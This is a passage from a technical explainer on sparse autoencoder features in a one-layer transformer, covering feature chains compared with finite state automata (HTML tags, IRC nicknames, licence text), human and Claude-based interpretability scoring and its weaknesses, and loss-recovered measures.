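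These results count against the idea that larger dictionaries lead to indivisible units, but they do not prove that the transformer builds the Einstein feature from those parts. Bricken and colleagues would also expect related features to share components, because such features have similar effects on the output. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The rest may include something specific to each feature, or may be unexplained only because the list of parts was short. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied two models and no very large dictionaries. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

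It is also doubtful that a dictionary's features are unique, since dictionaries trained with different random seeds differ too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that do not recur across runs still occupy much the same region of activation space in each run.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers what would follow if each feature had to match exactly one concept. A dictionary with fewer features than concepts must omit some concepts or mix several in one feature. One with more must contain unused features or duplicates. The right size therefore depends on which concepts are listed, and in how much detail. If the list has a single entry for "the" in mathematical prose, A/0/341 is the right unit and its descendants in A/2 are duplicates, but if it has an entry for each branch of mathematics, A/0/341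 is too broad.

Zhang and Wang also question whether enforcing more sparsity makes features finer. They measured how much of the total activation on each input comes from the same few features. In GPT-2 Small, this share tended to rise with sparsity in 17 of the 18 combinations of dictionary size and autoencoder design they compared. The penalty may therefore reduce the number of active features partly by turning off the weaker ones, without splitting the dominant ones any further.

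## HTML tags, variable names and other feature chains

Bricken and colleagues found groups of features that follow one another in regular patterns as the transformer generates text, and compared these groups to finite state automata. A feature that fires now can affect which features fire later because each token the transformer produces becomes input for the next step.

### Automata and feature chains

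A finite state automaton is a mathematical machine that reads symbols one at a time. It is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states, which is its only memory, and a rule gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. Formally, it consists of a set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function $\delta: Q\times\Sigma\to Q$.

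Programmers often write the names of constants in capitals joined by underscores, as in `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. An automaton can check such names with four states:

| Current state | Next state after a capital letter | Next state after an underscore |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Word | Error |
| Word | Word | Gap |
| Gap | Word | Error |
| Error | Error | Error |

If Word is the only accepting state, the automaton accepts `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. It rejects `ARRAY__MAX` because the second underscore leads to Error, and `ARRAY_` because it ends in Gap.

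In a feature chain, features take the place of states. One feature raises the probability of certain tokens, the transformer samples one of them, and that token activates another feature on the next step. Let $w_1,\dots,w_t$ be the tokens so far and $\mathbf{f}_t$ the feature activations on the latest one. Then

$$\mathbf{f}_t=F(w_1,\dots,w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}\sim p(\,\cdot\mid w_1,\dots,w_t),\qquad \mathbf{f}_{t+1}=F(w_1,\dots,w_{t+1})$$

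The activations $\mathbf{f}_t$ help determine the probabilities $p$, but they don't appear in the formula for $\mathbf{f}_{t+1}$. No attention block follows the MLP layer, so its output on one token can't reach the next token inside the network, and the features in a chain are linked only through the text. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues don't count these chains as circuits in the usual sense, where one part of a network feeds another through its weights.

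In a deeper transformer, a feature on one token could also help to activate another feature several tokens later through the next attention layer, even if the text stayed the same. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to score how much an active feature changes what its own position attends to in that layer, and how much it attracts attention from later positions.

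### One feature, then two

The simplest chain has a single feature. On a base64 token, A/0/45 raises the probability of tokens such as `Qg` and `zA`. Either of these continues the string, so the feature fires again. If the probability of staying in base64 were a constant $p$ at every step, a string would last $1/(1-p)$ tokens on average, which is 10 tokens for $p=0.9$ and 100 for $p=0.99$. This loop doesn't track how many characters have passed. Base64 in emails usually breaks into lines of 76 characters, and to put the breaks in the right places a transformer would also need something else, such as information the attention block gathers from earlier tokens.

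In the larger dictionary A/1, the loop becomes a small network where the digit feature A/1/2364 mostly leads to the letter feature A/1/2357. The letter feature can follow itself, but the digit feature rarely can.

Two features of A/0 respond to names like `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. A/0/207 fires on text in capitals and A/0/358 on underscores, and each promotes tokens that activate the other. They correspond roughly to the states Word and Gap in the table above. If the tokenizer cuts a long word such as ARRAY into two pieces, A/0/207 should fire twice in a row, just as the automaton stays in Word from one letter to the next.

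The two features have no equivalent of Error. If a person types `ARRAY__MAX`, A/0/358 can fire on both underscores, and the mistake shows up only as a low probability for the second one. On their own, the two features would also alternate forever, so the prediction of a space or bracket to end the name after `VALUE` must come from their weaker logit weights or from other parts of the transformer.

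### Characters that take two tokens

Pairs of this kind are common in languages whose characters the tokenizer splits in two. The Tamil letter ண (U+0BA3) has three bytes, `\xe0\xae\xa3`, which the tokenizer splits into the tokens `\xe0\xae` and `\xa3`. Each prefix covers 64 code points, so the Tamil block, which has 128, needs two prefixes, `\xe0\xae` and `\xe0\xaf`. The dictionary has one feature that fires on the prefixes and promotes suffixes, and another that fires on the suffixes and promotes prefixes.

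Chinese is less regular. Many common characters have a token of their own, while the tokenizer splits many others. The characters also occupy several large Unicode blocks, and the main one alone requires 328 different pairs of opening bytes. One might expect three features, for prefixes, suffixes and complete characters, but Bricken and colleagues found two:

| Feature fires on | Feature promotes |
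|---|---|
| Prefixes | Suffixes |
| Suffixes and complete characters | Prefixes and complete characters |

The Chinese features divide tokens by what can come next, as one would expect of a network trained only to predict the next token. A suffix and a complete character look nothing alike as tokens, but both end a character, so the next token after either can be another complete character or the first part of a split one. Similarly, in an automaton with the fewest possible states, two histories lead to the same state when exactly the same continuations can follow both.

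### HTML, one token at a time

HTML is the language of web pages. It marks the parts of a page with tags, which are names in angle brackets, such as `<div>` for a block of content and `<span>` for a piece of text within a line. Four features of A/0 produce the basic pattern:

- A/0/20 fires on the bracket that opens a tag and promotes tag names.
- A/0/0 fires on tag names and promotes the bracket that closes the tag.
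- A/0/30 fires on the closing bracket and promotes whitespace, such as spaces, tabs and new lines.
- A/0/494 fires on whitespace and promotes the opening bracket of a new tag.

Bricken and colleagues give `<div>\n\t\t<span>` as an example of what the system might generate, where `\n` is a new line and `\t` a tab. If the tokenizer treats the new line and the two tabs as one token, the transformer goes through the following steps:

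| Latest token | Active feature | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| `<` | A/0/20 | `div` |
| `div` | A/0/0 | `>` |
| `>` | A/0/30 | `\n\t\t` |
| `\n\t\t` | A/0/494 | `<` |
| `<` | A/0/20 | `span` |
| `span` | A/0/0 | `>` |

Feature A/0/20 is active before both `div` and `span`, so the chain explains why a tag name appears at that point but not which one. The choice of name could depend on how strongly A/0/20 fires, on other features, or on the attention block.

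The team calls these four steps the main path because HTML allows other paths. A closing bracket often precedes ordinary text, and some web pages leave out the whitespace between tags. Neuronpedia lists a feature from another model labelled "HTML tags and elements". The tokens this feature promotes most include `></`, `><` and `>`, with logit values of 1.11, 0.90 and 0.75. The first two each close one tag and open the next, so a single token can go from the end of a tag name to the start of another tag without whitespace.

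Many tags contain settings after the name, as in `<a href="...">`, where `href` introduces the address of a link. Bricken and colleagues point out that A/0/0 can lead to a token like `href`, but that the four A/0 features don't describe what comes next. A complete system would need states for the equals sign, the quotation marks and the address, which has its own internal patterns.

Browsers, which have to handle every possible page, follow WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the part of the HTML standard that defines the tokenizer as a state machine. Its "tag open state", after the bracket `<`, and its "tag name state", for the name, match A/0/20 and A/0/0 fairly well. After the closing bracket of an ordinary tag, the browser returns to the "data state" and stays there through any whitespace, whereas the transformer's dictionary has two features, A/0/30 and A/0/494, for the same stretch.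 A browser treats a space and a letter in much the same way here, but a text predictor benefits from a separate feature because a new tag is more likely to begin after the whitespace than before it.

The browser's tokenizer also depends on the list of elements still open on the page, according to Debian's *tokenization.txt*, an older version of the rules, so even its state machine isn't a pure finite automaton. HTML elements can be nested, and a page that opens a `<div>` and then a `<span>` should close the `<span>` first. A finite automaton can't track nesting of unlimited depth. The four features don't store a list of open elements either, so if the transformer closes the right element, it has to get information about the earlier tags through its attention block.

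### The same bracket in a chat log

In logs of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old system of online chat rooms, angle brackets enclose the name of the person writing. A different group of features from the one for HTML tags produces this pattern, as in the team's example `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`. Ubuntu is a version of the Linux operating system, and Bricken and colleagues presume that the Pile contains many chat logs about Linux. In his thesis, Bricken describes this group as a four-state machine, like the one for HTML.

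The IRC chain shows that the latest token alone doesn't determine the next feature. If it did, `<` would activate A/0/20 in a chat log too, and the transformer would tend to continue with `div` where it should write a nickname. The feature that activates on `<` must also depend on earlier text, which the attention block carries to the MLP layer.

It is hard to say how often context matters in this way for the one-layer transformer. *Tokenized SAEs* tried to predict which tokens would activate each feature in autoencoders on other models, and a single token was not enough for 24 per cent of the features. For the rest, one could draw many of the links just by comparing the tokens that one feature promotes with the tokens that activate another. That comparison would have missed the difference between a tag and a nickname.

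### A phrase from software licences

Many open-source programs begin with a licence notice in which the authors refuse to guarantee "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", so the transformer probably saw this phrase many times in training. In the dictionary A/4, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of features that reproduces part of the phrase. Each feature fires on one piece and promotes the next.

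Unlike the HTML system, this chain does not loop back to its beginning, so it runs once and stops. Every link therefore has to be reliable. If a passage takes ten tokens and the transformer has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it completes the passage correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, it does so about 90 per cent of the time.

The team found such chains only in large dictionaries, which have room for features that fire on very few tokens. In A/0, the same words presumably activate broader features for text in capitals or for legal language.

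A milder case is feature A/2/12310, which predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". The attention block could in principle make this prediction alone by attending to "COVID", but the transformer also uses its MLP layer.

Bricken and colleagues interpret the licence features as memorisation. The features are almost either on or off, and they respond to a very specific situation. In earlier experiments by the same group, toy networks trained on a small, repeated data set stored individual examples in superposition instead of learning general features. A licence notice that recurs in thousands of files may have a similar effect within a much larger data set. The team also relates the finding to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces its output through an unusual internal process.

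The authors were surprised that a layer with only 512 neurons could hold anything so narrow, and they expect the mechanism to be very noisy because many other features use the same neurons. A test on altered text would strengthen their interpretation. One could replace "MERCHANTABILITY" with another word, or put "FITNESS FOR A" in an advertisement for a gym. If the features rely on a memorised phrase, they should respond much less after either change, but if they rely on a general rule about legal English in capitals, they should fail only in the advertisement.

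### States that are partly on

An automaton is in only one state at a time, but several features can be active on the same token, so ten features that switch on and off independently would give 1,024 combinations. Features also vary in strength, while an automaton is either in a state or not. A weakly active feature makes the next step of the chain only slightly more likely.

Graded activations can be useful when the context is ambiguous. If a passage begins with `<`, it could be from a web page or a chat log, so the best prediction is a mixture of tag names and nicknames, weighted by how likely each kind of text is. Features for both chains could be partly active at this point, and the next token would usually show which kind of text it is. Bricken and colleagues observe that activation levels often seem to correspond to intensity or confidence, which would fit this interpretation.

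The hidden Markov model is a closer mathematical analogy. It moves between states with fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and can at best assign a probability to each state. The analogy still isn't exact, because feature activations don't add up to 1 and the transformer can use any earlier token in its context.

The number of states in a chain depends partly on which dictionary the researcher chooses. All the chains from the base64 loop to the HTML system come from A/0 or appear in their simplest form there, and A/0 is not overcomplete, meaning it has no more features than the layer has neurons. The team warns that HTML looks much more complicated in A/1. Features split in larger dictionaries, so one node becomes several with slightly different links.

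The chain that starts with the feature on `<` exists because tag names follow opening brackets in the training text. The transformer trained on text that people had already written, and each prediction counted separately, so training did not reward a feature for leading to a token that would activate another feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could have a different result, since a model then trains on text it generated itself. Its features could adapt to one another through the tokens they produce.

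### How one could measure a link

Bricken and colleagues report no transition probabilities for the chains. They infer the links from which tokens activate each feature and which tokens its logit weights promote. This is evidence that the links exist, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

Counting would be a poor way to fill the gap. A researcher could record how often A/0/0 fires on the token after A/0/20, but the two would follow each other in ordinary HTML even if A/0/20 had no effect on the predictions, because a tag name comes after the bracket anyway. Ablation could separate the feature's own contribution from the rest:

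$$L_{ij}=\sum_{v}\big[p(v)-p_{-i}(v)\big]\,a_j(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the normal probability of the next token $v$, $p_{-i}(v)$ is its probability with feature $i$ set to zero, and $a_j(v)$ is 1 if feature $j$ would fire on $v$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tokens that activate A/0/0 have a total probability of 0.7 after `<`, and that ablating A/0/20 reduces this to 0.3. The transition probability is 0.7, but A/0/20 accounts for only 0.4 of it. The rest comes from the attention block, the path around the MLP layer and the other features.

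Such a measurement would take little compute in a one-layer transformer. The features on the next token depend only on the text, so a researcher could append each likely token in turn and record which features fire.

### Experiments with known states

Nobody knows the correct list of states in real text, so later researchers have used artificial data. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained transformers on sequences from a machine with 100 states. From each state, the machine can move to ten others, which are fixed in advance and equally likely. The data contain only the two digits of each state's number, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes the six tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and the transformer has to learn where each state begins and ends.

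Their method forces the transformer to use discrete units. It learns a long list of vectors, called codes, and at chosen points in the network it replaces the activation vector with the sum of the $k$ codes most similar to it. With $k=1$, exactly one code is active at each point, always at full strength, much as an automaton is in one state at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which leaves the transformer unchanged, this method requires training the transformer further.

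Tamkin and colleagues found some codes that fire on the second digit of a particular state and others that fire on a particular digit after a particular state. Together, the 100 states and 686 state-digit combinations far outnumber the 128 neurons in each MLP layer. As state detectors, the codes had an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neuron at the same recall.

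They also tested the links causally by replacing the codes for the current state with those for another state in 500 random transitions and letting the transformer predict the next digit. Changing the codes in the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to digits that fit the other state, while changing them in only one layer had a much smaller effect. No comparable experiment exists for the HTML features, although pinning one of them and reading the transformer's next few tokens would be similar.

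Even on data from a true finite state machine, the transformer worked better with many units active at once. With one code at each point, as in the version analysed, it made valid transitions only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a transformer without codes. (Random guessing among the 100 states would give 10 per cent.) With 128 codes active at each point, the share of valid transitions rose to 96 per cent, but a network with 128 active codes is no longer in one recognisable state.

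*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) describes a method that treats the transformer more like a closed box. It uses one of the network's internal vectors to represent the state, then applies the standard L* algorithm to build a deterministic automaton that behaves like the network. L* checks how the network classifies chosen strings, proposes an automaton, and revises it whenever its classifications differ from the network's. The paper calls the resulting state transitions a "simulation" of how transformers process formal languages, not a true picture of it. Even if an automaton classifies every string as the network does, its steps may have nothing in common with the network's internal steps.

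Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested how easily one can find a state machine that the network did not learn. He trained two-layer transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models with four states, grouped the internal activations into four clusters, and treated each cluster as a state. He then counted the transitions between clusters and compared them with the true transition table. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

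| Activations | States easy to infer | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained, with shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

When the states could be identified from the symbols, the clusters recovered the transitions well, but they did almost as well in a transformer with random weights, because the input already contained the pattern and the untrained network preserved enough of it. Training clearly helped only in the middle case. In the hardest case, the recovered table was no better than with shuffled labels.

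An opening bracket and a tag name are visible in the text, so A/0/20 and A/0/0 firing in the right order would be only weak evidence that the transformer had learned anything about HTML. The logit weights are better evidence, because a network with random weights would not be expected to promote tag names after a bracket.

X also found that a sparse autoencoder did not recover the transitions better than the raw activations did. His autoencoder had only 128 hidden units, and he trained it for only two passes through the data, so the result is weak evidence about dictionaries as large and as thoroughly trained as A/1.

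## How interpretable the other features in the dictionary are

Bricken and colleagues scored a random sample of A/1's features, both by hand and with a language model, to find out how interpretable a typical feature is, not just the hand-picked ones.

The researchers first removed 460 of the 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million tokens. The other 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

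### Features that almost never fire

A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. In many dictionaries, the densities form two groups. In A/16, for example, one group centres on about one token in 100,000 and the other on about one in 10 million. The team calls the second group the ultralow-density cluster. Almost all the features in the denser group seemed interpretable to the team, but almost none in the ultralow-density cluster did.

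Bricken and colleagues think the ultralow-density features are an artefact of training the autoencoder and do not correspond to anything in the transformer. Longer training kills more of them, so many may be units that are already dying. A unit that fires on one vector in 10 million gets only about 800 chances to improve in 8 billion training vectors. Resampling does not replace it either, because it still counts as alive. The 12,500 steps between checks cover about 102 million vectors, in which such a unit would typically fire about ten times.

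A feature that fires on fewer than one token in a million could be an artefact, but it could also represent a very rare kind of text. Larger dictionaries contained rarer features, and in some of them the two groups overlap in frequency. In those cases, the team separates the groups using each feature's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. The artefact explanation is still uncertain, partly because Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, found rare features that shared a direction across random seeds in another model.

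### Scoring by hand

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one he wrote an interpretation, based on the tokens it promotes and on examples from its whole range of activation. He then gave points for five things:

| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
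| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether the promoted tokens that fit stand apart in effect size from those that don't | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a perfect score for the promoted tokens leaves no misfits to separate.

The team divided the activation range of each feature and neuron, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them. Jermyn scored each sampled interval against his interpretation of the whole feature. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, and by the team's subjective standard a score above 8 is quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form any hypothesis about it.

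Sampling examples from equal intervals of activation keeps a polysemantic neuron from seeming interpretable on the basis of its strongest examples alone. If a neuron's activation reached 10 on academic citations but never exceeded 6 on Korean text, its strongest examples would all be citations. Choosing active tokens at random would not work well either, because most activations are weak and the sample would contain few strong ones.

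Many features fitted their interpretation across their whole activation range. Bricken writes that others did so only in the top 60 per cent of the range and quickly became harder to interpret below that. One possible cause is that a learned direction lies at a slight angle to the ideal one. If the encoder's direction is off by 15 degrees, an unrelated signal of strength 10 in the direction of the tilt produces an activation of about 2.6 ($10\sin 15°$, ignoring the bias). Such signals would make the feature hard to interpret when it is weakly active, even if it fits its interpretation when strongly active.

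The median of 12 therefore applies to intervals, not tokens. In an invented example, the bottom four intervals of a feature contain 90 per cent of its active tokens, and only the top seven intervals fit the interpretation. Most of the intervals would score well, but they would contain only 10 per cent of the active tokens. The team responds that strong activations account for most of a feature's effect on the predictions.

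The team also gave every feature the same chance of selection, regardless of how much it matters to the transformer. This would make the dictionary look more interpretable than it is if the important features were harder to interpret, but the team suspects they are easier to interpret, based on inspecting the most active features.

The sample is small. Even if all 162 units had been features, they would make up less than 5 per cent of the 3,636 features left after the exclusions. Intervals from the same feature also share an interpretation, so the 412 scores are not independent. The exclusions matter less, because if all 460 excluded features scored zero, the median for the whole dictionary would be the score now at about the 44th percentile of the rest.

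Relying on one rater is a more serious weakness, especially as he was an author. Despite the blinding, he may still have been able to tell features from neurons, because a neuron that responds to several kinds of text looks different from a feature that responds to one. However, a lenient rater could more easily turn a 7 into a 9 than a 0 into a 12, so the gap between features and neurons is more reliable than the exact score of either.

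### Scoring with a language model

For a larger sample, the team used the language model Claude 2 and a method adapted from one that researchers at OpenAI had devised for neurons. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from 49 examples, then used it in a separate conversation to predict the feature's activation on 60 new ones:

| Kind of example | For writing the explanation | For testing it |
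|---|---|---|
| Strongest interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals | 24 (two each) | 24 (two each) |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Strongly activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |

The examples in the last row make the test much harder to pass with a vague explanation. If a feature fires on "the" in machine learning papers, these examples contain "the" in other kinds of text. An explanation that mentions only the word "the" would wrongly predict activations on them, which would lower its score.

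When writing the explanation, Claude also saw the tokens whose scores the feature raises and lowers most. In the test, it saw only the explanation, the new text and eight worked examples from other features. Each test example was nine tokens long, and Claude made 540 predictions per feature, each on a scale from 0 to 9. The score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations, which compares only their ranks, so predictions in the right order get the maximum score even if their values are too high or too low. When Claude predicted the same value everywhere, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a score of zero.

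Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. For 13 per cent of features and 19 per cent of neurons, it failed to mark off its final explanation, so the test included its full reasoning, which could contain words that activate the feature or neuron. Scores for long and short explanations did not differ significantly.

Bricken and colleagues used the same explanations to test how features affect the model's predictions. Given an explanation, Claude judged whether each of 100 tokens could plausibly come next. Half the tokens were random and half were from those the feature or neuron promotes most. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time on average for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Guessing on 100 tokens would give between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95 per cent of the time, so the average neuron's score is within the range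 of chance for a single unit, while the average feature's is well above it.

Claude had already seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation, so this is not quite an independent check. Because the test left those ten out, a good result shows that the explanation also fits the next fifty.

### Why weighting pushes many scores towards zero

Half of the 60 test examples come from a feature's activation intervals, whereas in ordinary text the feature hardly ever fires. The team tried to correct for this by weighting the examples. They gave each token from random text a weight of 1, and each token from an interval a weight equal to the feature's density times the share of its activations in that interval. With these weights, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores fell relatively little.

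For a feature that fires on one token in a thousand, more than 99 per cent of the score depends on the ten random examples. These contain 90 tokens with a total weight of 90, while the other 450 tokens have a total weight of at most 0.45. The feature would probably not fire on any of the 90 random tokens, and one wrong prediction that it does can outweigh every correct prediction on the other 450. This affects neurons less because they fire on almost half of the tokens in the random examples.

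The weighted scores are a poor measure of whether a feature has a clear meaning, since they favour explanations that almost always predict zero. But they do give reason for caution about using the explanations as detectors, because an explanation that ranks tokens well enough in a balanced test can still produce far too many false positives in ordinary text.

Later tests often avoid the middle of the activation range. *SAEBench* uses ten random passages, plus two with the highest activations and two drawn in proportion to activation strength, and has a language model predict which ones activate the feature. The model can do well by separating strong activations from none, so a high score is weaker evidence of monosemanticity than a high score across all activation intervals.

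### Scores that do not depend on the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a similar weakness in scores stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 Small. In those tests, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit. Passages that activate the feature are 17 tokens long, and in 91 per cent of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. (Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. With random positions for the marks on inactive passages, the rule still scored 0.880.)

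The test on A/1 may have had a similar flaw. The team's website shows each selected token with four tokens on either side, giving nine tokens in total, the same length as the test examples. Suppose the test used these windows, and each feature fired only on the middle token of the 30 interval examples. A rule that predicted activity on the middle token of all 60 examples would reach a correlation of about 0.69 without using any explanation of the feature. The rule would do worse on neurons, which fire on many more tokens, so it could even create a gap in scores between features and neurons.

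It is unclear whether Claude used such a rule. Chen found little sign that language models did, although only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. He also cut passages at random points, which removes the clue, and gave the models explanations of other features as a control. One commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanation and at 0.013 when it had a wrong one, so the explanations do contain information. Swapping explanations between A/1 features would show how much of Claude's score came from the explanations.

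Features can also score highly without depending on anything the transformer learned. On the activation test, features from a transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those of A/1. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores for trained and randomised versions of larger models.

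### How far people and language models agree

Two small studies support automated scoring. *C²R* (2026) reports that three people repeated the test on 30 features and that GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. Scores for whole features agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two blinded researchers judged whether the interpretations of 40 features were plausible. One agreed with the automated verdict on 38 features and the other on 37.

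*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no written explanations. Instead, a rater has to spot the one passage that doesn't belong with a feature's other examples. Two people's results on 40 features correlated at 0.87, which is some reassurance about relying on a single human rater. Claude's results correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

Agreement was lower when experts had to decide why an explanation failed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three experts to sort the 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from those with no coherent pattern. A second rater for A/1 might likewise have classified many borderline features differently.

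According to the experts' labels, 45 to 51 per cent of the Gemma features were well explained, and most of the others had no clear pattern. These shares are rough, because each expert gave a final label to only 85 to 106 features by hand and software extended the labels to the rest, often wrongly. The experts also studied a deeper model and used a different standard, so their results don't contradict the median of 12 for A/1.

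Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by automated scores alone. Of the features that a separate review had classed as having no coherent pattern, this method accepted 58 per cent as well explained. Conversely, when Tian and colleagues looked at features that fired reliably on new text but had low automated scores, most seemed interpretable.

A rater who scores one feature at a time can't see gaps like those left by absorption. In the Gemma dictionary, one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fires on "state". Both had accurate explanations, but the first appeared not to fire on "state", and an expert noticed this only by reading the two side by side. Jermyn's rubric has no item for such gaps, so the Arabic feature A/1/3450 could receive full marks despite missing the prefix "al-".

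## Whether the transformer uses the features or they only reflect its training text

A feature can have an obvious meaning to a human reader yet reflect only a pattern in the text that plays no part in the transformer's predictions. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility, and their main answer concerns what the features predict.

### The argument from predictions

The autoencoder trains on the transformer's MLP activations and has no access to the matrices that come after them, but a feature's logit weights depend on those matrices.

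A pattern in the text could pass through the first part of the transformer and appear as a feature, even if the transformer had learned nothing about it. We wouldn't then expect the later matrices to turn the feature into sensible predictions. If a feature fires on Hebrew and the later matrices turn its direction into higher scores for Hebrew characters, the transformer must have learned to use that direction to predict Hebrew, because the text and the autoencoder alone can't produce this match. Bricken and colleagues find such matches in the logit weights, and the results of ablating and pinning the Arabic feature are consistent with them.

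The match between the text a feature fires on and its logit weights is not guaranteed. The second MLP matrix turns 512 numbers into 128, so it maps at least 384 of the 512 dimensions to zero. Changing the activations along those dimensions would not affect any prediction. The autoencoder's loss treats all 512 dimensions alike, so a feature could in principle lie entirely in the dimensions that the matrix maps to zero and have logit weights of zero, even if it fired reliably on Hebrew.

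### What the match leaves open

The match shows that a direction carries information the transformer uses. It doesn't show that the direction is a separate unit of the transformer, because directions that nobody learned from a dictionary can pass the same test. (This objection is a piece of reasoning, not an experimental result.)

Take the average activation vector on Arabic text, subtract the average on all text, and call the difference $\boldsymbol\delta$. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the vector for which $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is the MLP layer's contribution to the score of an Arabic token, in the same linear approximation as the logit weights. If the layer helps to predict that token in Arabic text, its contribution there is higher than average:

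$$\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf{u}=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}\mid\text{Arabic}]-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}]>0$$

So $\boldsymbol\delta$ promotes Arabic tokens, although it is only a difference between two averages. The same calculation works for any category of text in which the layer changes the predictions, including arbitrary ones such as "Arabic or base64".

We also can't tell from the match how many units the transformer has. Suppose it has one unit for Arabic news and another for Arabic poetry. Their directions are at right angles, and each has a logit weight of 0.5 for Arabic letters. If a dictionary has a single feature halfway between them, that feature's logit weight is $0.5\sqrt2\approx0.71$, higher than either real unit's. Ablating this feature would also harm the predictions, because it would remove part of both units' contributions.

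The test is better at detecting crude mixtures. It distinguishes the Arabic feature from the neuron most similar to it, which promotes Russian and Korean tokens. A direction that promotes mostly one kind of token is unlikely to be a blend of unrelated units, but it could still be an average of several similar ones.

### How much of the layer's work the dictionary preserves

Logit weights test features one at a time. To test a whole dictionary, Bricken and colleagues replace the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the transformer predicts. Let $L$ be the loss with the original activations, $\hat L$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ the loss with all the activations set to zero. The loss recovered is

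$$R=\frac{L_0-\hat L}{L_0-L}$$

If the three losses were 4.00, 4.21 and 5.00, the reconstruction would recover $0.79/1.00$, or 79 per cent. These losses are invented, but 79 per cent is the actual figure for A/1. The dictionary A/5, which has 32 times as many features, recovers 94.5 per cent.

These percentages probably overstate the features' contribution, because removing the layer entirely is a weak baseline. The rest of the transformer has adapted to the layer's usual output, and zeroing the layer removes even the part of that output that hardly varies. An autoencoder with every feature switched off still outputs its bias $\mathbf{b}_d$, which resembles a typical activation vector. If this constant vector alone gave a loss of 4.40 in the example, it would account for 60 of the 79 percentage points. With 4.40 instead of 5.00 as the baseline, the features would recover $0.19/0.40$, a little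 under half.

Bricken and colleagues add that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages, in informal experiments whose data they do not show. Much of the layer's benefit is therefore easy to obtain, and a dictionary could recover 79 per cent while missing many of the layer's rarer functions. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to take more features than the last. The results for A/5 fit this expectation, since it has about 127,000 more features than A/1 but recovers only 15.5 percentage points more.

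The measure also depends only on the sum of the features. The 512 neurons would recover 100 per cent because they reproduce their own activations perfectly, yet many of them are polysemantic. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show a similar problem on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Their task is harder than A/1's if the transformer has only a few thousand features, but nobody knows how many it has.

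The total also does not show which features matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, removing features that recur across training runs raised the loss far more than removing four times as many features that do not.

A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the value a language model predicts from the feature's written explanation. The loss would then measure how much of the layer people can explain, not just how much the autoencoder can reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a naive version with 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage.

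### A dictionary for a transformer with shuffled weights

The team trained a dictionary on a copy of transformer A with the entries shuffled within each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the numbers but destroys the arrangement that training produced, so this dictionary helps show how much the text contributes by itself.

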